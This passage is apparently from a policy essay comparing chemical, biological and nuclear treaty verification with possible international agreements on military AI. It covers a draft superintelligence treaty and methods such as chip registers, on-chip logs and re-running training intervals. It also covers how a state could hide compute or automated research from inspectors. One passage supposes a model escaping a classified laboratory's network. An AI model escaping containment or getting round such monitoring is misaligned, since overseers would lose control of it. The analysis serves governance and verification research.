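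If Russia had built the same bomblet, American officials would probably have called it a breach. The United States hadn't mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that members are supposed to exchange, and no international body had the authority to examine the projects and decide whether they broke the convention. Six weeks before the *Times* story, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added mandatory declarations and visits to the convention. It argued that these measures wouldn't catch cheaters and would put biodefense and commercial secrets at risk.

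### Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and military sites aren't exempt. OPCW staff monitored the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tons of chemical agents that members declared. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying its own in July 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to commercial chemical plants.

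For sites that a country hasn't declared, any member can ask for a challenge inspection.

1. The member sends the OPCW a request that names the site and the suspected breach.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of its 41 members.
3. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country.
4. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and give it some access inside within 108 hours.

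A government could therefore have five days' notice before the first inspector enters the building. That is long enough to remove documents or a small batch of chemicals, but probably not to clean every trace from pipes and drains.

Under managed access, the host can limit what inspectors see once they are inside. It may cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computers. It may also ask the team to choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all, and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. If the host keeps something hidden, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. Aircraft builders and weapons laboratories can protect their secrets under these rules. British officials tested similar methods at military sites before the convention was finished.

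In almost 30 years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused country might respond with one of its own. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence about where to look, and if the inspectors find nothing, a cheater can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. Governments have preferred private questions and special investigations. Supporters say the possibility of a challenge deters cheating, but that threat becomes less convincing after decades without use.

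American law further weakens the threat of inspection. The 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The convention gives members no such right, so a refusal would probably violate it. As a condition of ratification, the Senate also barred samples from leaving the country for testing. A president would be most tempted to refuse an inspection of a secret laboratory, and other governments can cite the American law when they do the same.

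Syria shows how far the OPCW can get without challenge inspections. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But OPCW staff found traces of nerve agents that didn't match the declaration, and in April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been part of the program.

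The chemist Vil Mirzayanov gave the first warning about Russia's Novichoks, a secret group of nerve agents, when he described them publicly in 1992. He went to jail for it. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok to poison a former spy in Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, and Russia denied the accusation. Britain didn't ask for a challenge inspection, perhaps because a small laboratory would have been easy to empty by then.

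### What the more successful treaties had in common

| Treaty | Access to secret military sites | Serious violations | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None required in the five nuclear states | Iraq, North Korea | A defector; plutonium samples |
| New START | Missile, submarine and bomber bases | Russia's refusal of inspections and data | Russia refused openly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Soviet Union | Anthrax deaths; defectors |
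| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any site in principle | Syria | Chemical attacks; samples |

New START probably constrained secret military forces best, but the weapons it covered were also the easiest to track. A missile is large, takes years to replace and can be marked with an identifying number. Silos don't move, and submarines have to return to port. A biological weapons program can grow its stock from one vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines, so there may be nothing useful to count before a war starts. An AI data center has some features of both, since its chips can be counted but their use isn't visible from outside.

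Fixed sites help only if inspectors know where they are. Iraq's bomb program occupied large buildings, some a short walk from rooms that the IAEA visited. Shea's *On Creating the TPNW Verification System* lists access to military installations and hidden sites among the most difficult problems for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Better sensors don't solve this problem, and in most of these cases an insider had to say where to look.

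Inspectors' access depends on whether the host country wants the treaty to work. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then let IAEA staff visit former weapons sites and read years of production records because it wanted the world to believe the bombs were gone. Iraq admitted inspectors only after losing a war, and obstructed them for years. Russia accepted roughly 160 American inspections under New START, then stopped when its government decided the treaty was no longer worth keeping, although the sites and rules had not changed.

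It's hard to say how much inspections improve compliance, because governments tend to accept intrusive checks when they already expect to comply. The Soviet Union might never have signed the Biological Weapons Convention if it had required inspections, and the Soviet program would then have been legal. But without inspectors, other countries couldn't confirm their suspicions about it for more than a decade.

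These treaties also restricted research less than they restricted finished weapons. New START let both sides design any weapons they wanted, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans development without mentioning research. The Additional Protocol comes closest to covering research, because a country must declare government research on enriching uranium even if the laboratory hasn't used any uranium yet. But this duty applies to research on making nuclear fuel and bomb material, so a team that only designs a bomb on a computer may have nothing to declare.

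## International agreements on military AI and how compliance could be checked

None of the international texts on military AI restricts research, whether by people or AI systems. Most of these texts are voluntary and concern how armed forces use AI, so a state could support them all and still run the hypothetical laboratory. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would forbid the laboratory's project, but enforcing it would require checking what happens inside secret data centers, and much of the technology for that doesn't exist yet.

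### What governments have agreed

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. It isn't legally binding. It asks states to test military AI throughout its life and to develop it by methods that their own defense staff can audit. It doesn't limit how capable a system may be or how much of the design work a model may do, so a US laboratory could follow it by keeping good records for the Pentagon.

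The same month, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Support has since shrunk. China didn't endorse the text of the next summit, held in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign.

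In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, including design and development. Only Russia and North Korea opposed the resolution. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and no rule of international law forbids automated AI research, so the resolution doesn't restrict laboratories that do it.

The longest-running negotiations on military AI concern autonomous weapons and take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this at the convention's review conference in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether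 it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN committee's call for negotiations.

Some observers want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where one country can't block the rest, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions were negotiated that way. Both ban development as well as use, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either. A protocol inside the convention might attract more of the major powers but cover less. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not research on them. Either kind of agreement might also fail to cover the laboratory's successor model, which isn't a weapon.

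Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a shared political statement with no way to check compliance, and a country could use AI to design other models without violating it.

The US–China dialogue that followed the September 2026 summit was meant to cover the risks and benefits of AI, and the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing says it respects that wording but continues to say "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House hasn't specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

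US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Sharing testing practices and holding these talks would not limit what either government builds.

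The planned US-China AI incident channel could matter if it covers accidents during research. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution lists such accidents alongside deliberate attacks in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If a model escaped the network of a classified US laboratory, Washington might use the channel to warn Beijing. But the warning would also reveal the laboratory, so officials would be tempted to wait and try to contain the model themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules would have to cover government laboratories too.

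### A draft treaty with no military exemption

The most detailed proposal to bind governments comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI much more capable than people, possibly for decades. Each state would have to obey the limits itself and impose them on its companies. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft makes no exception that would let a few powerful states keep what other states are forbidden to have.

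These articles matter most for a military laboratory:

- Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that predate the treaty. Before any run above 10²², the state must show officials the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Article V makes states register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. The register includes locations and, where possible, serial numbers. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
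- Article VII requires continuous checks on what registered chips are doing. If the checks can't rule out forbidden work, the chips must be switched off.
- Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. States may not fund, host or teach the research that the treaty's technical body prohibits.
- Article IX allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.
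- Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

Article VII's one concession to secrecy is that sensitive sites may get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring their data centers. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may find this unfair. The concession also depends on automated checks that work. Until they do, it seems that under Article VII a secret agency must either let inspectors in or switch off its chips, including those its analysts use every day.

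A more serious weakness is that challenge inspections need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The council at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single member can veto an inspection.

Under Article XII, states may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities working toward superintelligence, and the other parties should not treat this as aggression. That might deter a small country, but a nuclear-armed state would probably regard a strike on its own military laboratory as an act of war, even if it had signed the agreement.

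Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and they outline smaller steps that could lead to one. In an early stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their high-consequence AI systems and data center locations, and would give notice before very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches. Advance notice of a training run would do more than the incident channel because it would apply even when nothing had gone wrong.

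Distrust is the obvious obstacle to a treaty on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favors international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. The Soviet biological program shows that a state can support an agreement and then violate it. But Chinese officials have similar reasons to suspect an American program, and Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. If both sides are right to be suspicious, a treaty's value depends on how well compliance can be checked.

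### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its declared computing accurately, and that it isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. Some methods are good for one task and useless for the other.

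Registering chips helps find undeclared computing. Finding a hidden data center looks difficult, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors used in AI, and even secret programs have probably bought from suppliers that keep records. The American spy agencies' $9 billion chip order, for example, would appear in a supplier's sales figures. Inspectors could compare those figures with the register and ask about any difference. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and China also makes its own chips.

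Satellites can find larger data centers from their substations, cooling equipment and heat. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, less reliable at 1,000, and no help at 100. Electricity records could help too, though a government might hide a data center inside another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter. One suggestion in the draft is to visit every smelter to confirm that it still makes aluminum.

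Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing from the chips' own records. A chip with suitable security features could log each program it runs and sign the log so that any alteration would be noticed. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually give the clearest picture of all, but they describe severe security problems, and existing chips may need replacing. China would also have little reason to trust logs from American-designed chips in an American laboratory, since the designer might have built in a way to falsify them.

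Devices outside the chips may be easier for both sides to accept. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a sensor measures their power use. Inspectors then check whether the readings match the declared work. Both sides could examine the devices before installing them, and some of the devices would work with existing chips.

Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared training run:

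1. The laboratory saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the code and data it used in between.
2. When the run is over, the inspectors pick some intervals at random.
3. They repeat the training for those intervals on a computer that both sides trust.
4. They check whether each result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences.

If the laboratory falsified 5 percent of the intervals, 50 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of

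1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Repeating even a small part of a large run takes a lot of computation. If a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is divided into 10,000 intervals, repeating 50 of them would take 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 70 days on 100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A trusted computer could do this inside the secret site and report only whether the results match, much as an information barrier does for a warhead. But this method can't reveal a run that the laboratory never declared.

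People can reveal more about a project's purpose than any of these devices can. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so an intelligence service could follow many of their careers. If several of them stopped publishing and took vaguely described government jobs, the service would have reason to ask why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that scientists in both countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

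A whistleblower could tell the inspectors about a violation. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent this, forbid prosecution, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. But an American who told foreign inspectors about a classified laboratory today could go to prison under the espionage laws, so Congress would have to change those laws first. Whistleblowers in other countries face similar risks. After Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, described it to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

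Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They expect that states could get around chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### How visible a large training run would be

A very large run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips. Suppose a state wants to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times California's threshold, in 100 days. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at a common precision, but programs usually manage well under half of that, so take 4 × 10¹⁴. The state would need

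5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice the site.

Newer chips make the same run less conspicuous. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can each achieve roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate assumed for the hypothetical laboratory. At that rate, the state needs about 58,000 chips, which draw between 87 and 116 megawatts at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. If the state can wait 400 days, it needs about 14,500 chips and less than 30 megawatts.

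Better methods reduce the requirement further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a state could get the same result in 100 days with about 6,400 chips and 10 to 13 megawatts of power. A treaty that relied on satellites would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

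### Small experiments and borrowed chips

Automated research may not involve a large run until late in a project. Suppose a model looks for a better training method by running 4,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, a tenth of the size that would require approval under Article IV. Together, the experiments would occupy 1,000 current chips for about 46 days and draw at most 2 megawatts. Satellites would probably miss this, and the checks that Baker and colleagues studied are meant for larger projects that run thousands of chips for several months.

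The draft treaty would still cover this project, because the state must register a cluster of 1,000 chips, and Article VIII could forbid the research itself. But inspectors would have trouble recognizing the research. Checks that only look for large training runs wouldn't detect a model reading the results of one experiment and proposing the next, because running a finished model is permitted. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, but this hinders training much more than running a model, so it wouldn't stop a model from planning experiments or writing code.

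Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They weren't very worried about this in August 2025, because the models of the time didn't seem able to contribute much to such research. Models have improved considerably since then, so that assumption is less safe now.

The proposal includes an indirect check in which inspectors would compare the methods used in approved training runs with a list of permitted techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. This could work well against a state that wants to use its discoveries in runs it declares, but it wouldn't help if the state saved them for a secret run.

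A state could also hide the research inside a large declared facility. Suppose a site has 100,000 current chips that serve models to government employees, and the operator diverts 2 percent of them. In 100 days those 2,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 17 times the draft's limit for a training run. To notice the diversion, inspectors would have to know to within 2 percent how much power the declared work should use. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved research problems. The operator could also explain a discrepancy by claiming that its software was slightly inefficient, which would often be true.

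### Nuclear arms control or cyber norms

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Ashley Deeks (2023) doubts that governments will reach a treaty of this kind. Deeks argues that regulation of national security AI is more likely to resemble that of hostile cyber operations than that of nuclear weapons, and expects most of the rules to be domestic. Small groups of like-minded states would develop AI according to their own values and use espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals who misuse it.

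Cyber norms show what an agreement without inspections might look like. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on voluntary peacetime norms, one of which was not to damage another country's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied involvement, and no inspectors had the right to examine anyone's computers.

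AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* supports Deeks's side of the argument. AI is a general-purpose technology with far more uses than uranium enrichment, so governments want it for their economies as well as their armies, and they may have less control over its spread.

Verification researchers point out that frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers, while a hacker needs only an ordinary computer. This makes large-scale AI easier to monitor than cyber weapons, and perhaps easier than uranium was in the 1940s. Baker and colleagues also argue that rivals can cooperate quickly after a severe shock, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks. If a catastrophe or near miss persuaded both governments to act, they would need verification methods that had already been built and tested.

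Deeks partly agrees, writing in *Year Ahead* that a global agreement on autonomous weapons will be very difficult "absent an international crisis". The two sides therefore differ mainly over how likely such a crisis is, and whether verification would then be good enough to matter.

The diplomacy of 2026 fits Deeks's prediction better, since none of it produced binding rules. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) points out, however, that countries have sometimes kept to informal limits on a technology, or shown restraint without any formal agreement. The long halt in American nuclear explosive tests is partly an example, since the United States never ratified the test ban treaty. But informal restraint works best when each side can see what the other is doing.

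For that reason, Deeks's comparison seems to fit automated research better than the largest training runs. Like a cyber weapon, a program of small experiments is cheap, easy to hide and hard to distinguish from legitimate work. A 100-megawatt data center is more like a missile silo, because other countries can see it.

### The laboratory under the draft treaty

The hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 chips, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, so foreign intelligence agencies could probably find it. Each of its four 45-day runs is about 39 times the draft treaty's limit.

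| Method | What it could show about the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Sales records and the chip register | The agency owns 10,000 advanced chips |
| Satellites and power data | The building draws 15 to 20 megawatts |
| On-chip records and network taps | The chips carried out four large training runs |
| Re-running samples | The declared runs happened as described, or didn't |
| Inspectors in the building | The chips have the fast connections that large-scale training needs |
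| Interviews and whistleblowers | A model, not the staff, chose the experiments |

The draft treaty would ban all training of this size, whoever directs it, so inspectors would only have to show that the runs were too large. A treaty could instead copy the permit rule proposed for American law, which applies when an AI system chooses and runs the experiments. This would restrict less research, but a foreign government would find compliance much harder to check, because inspectors would also need the laboratory's internal records or a witness.

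Speed would be a problem under either version. The draft's limit for further training of an older model is 10²³ operations, which the laboratory's chips could reach in less than three hours. They could reach the 10²⁴ limit for new models in 28 hours. The Executive Council would need time to decide on a challenge inspection, and once it approves one, the host has up to 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Outside inspectors would usually arrive after a breach had happened. To prevent a breach, inspectors or their instruments would have to be in the building before the run began.

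The United States could also veto the inspection. A better design would copy New START, which gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other couldn't veto. If China could choose five American data centers a year, the Pentagon would have to assume that the laboratory might be one of them. Managed access could keep the inspectors away from unrelated secrets, but the Pentagon would still have to let Chinese officials into one of its classified data centers.
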